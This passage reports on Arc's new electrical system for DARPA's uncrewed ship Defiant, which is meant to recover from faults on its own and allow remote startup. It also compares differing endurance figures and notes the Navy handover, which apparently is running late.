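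On 23 November that year, the boat builder Arc announced that it would supply a new electrical system for Defiant, in a press release that Seapower published as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026). The system is meant to detect faults and recover from them by itself. It will also let people start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that Arc says once required a technician. Because nobody can board the ship, a complete power shutdown in mid-ocean that only a technician could fix would leave it drifting until someone towed it home.

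Arc gave Defiant's endurance as up to 90 days, while DARPA still describes a ship designed to run for up to a year. The 90-day figure may refer to the next demonstration, or the endurance goal may now be lower.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy had planned to take over the ship in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. DefenseScoop reported in August 2025 that the transfer would follow the demonstration at sea. Arc was still advising DARPA on the installation in late November, according to the company's announcement, so the handover was probably running late.
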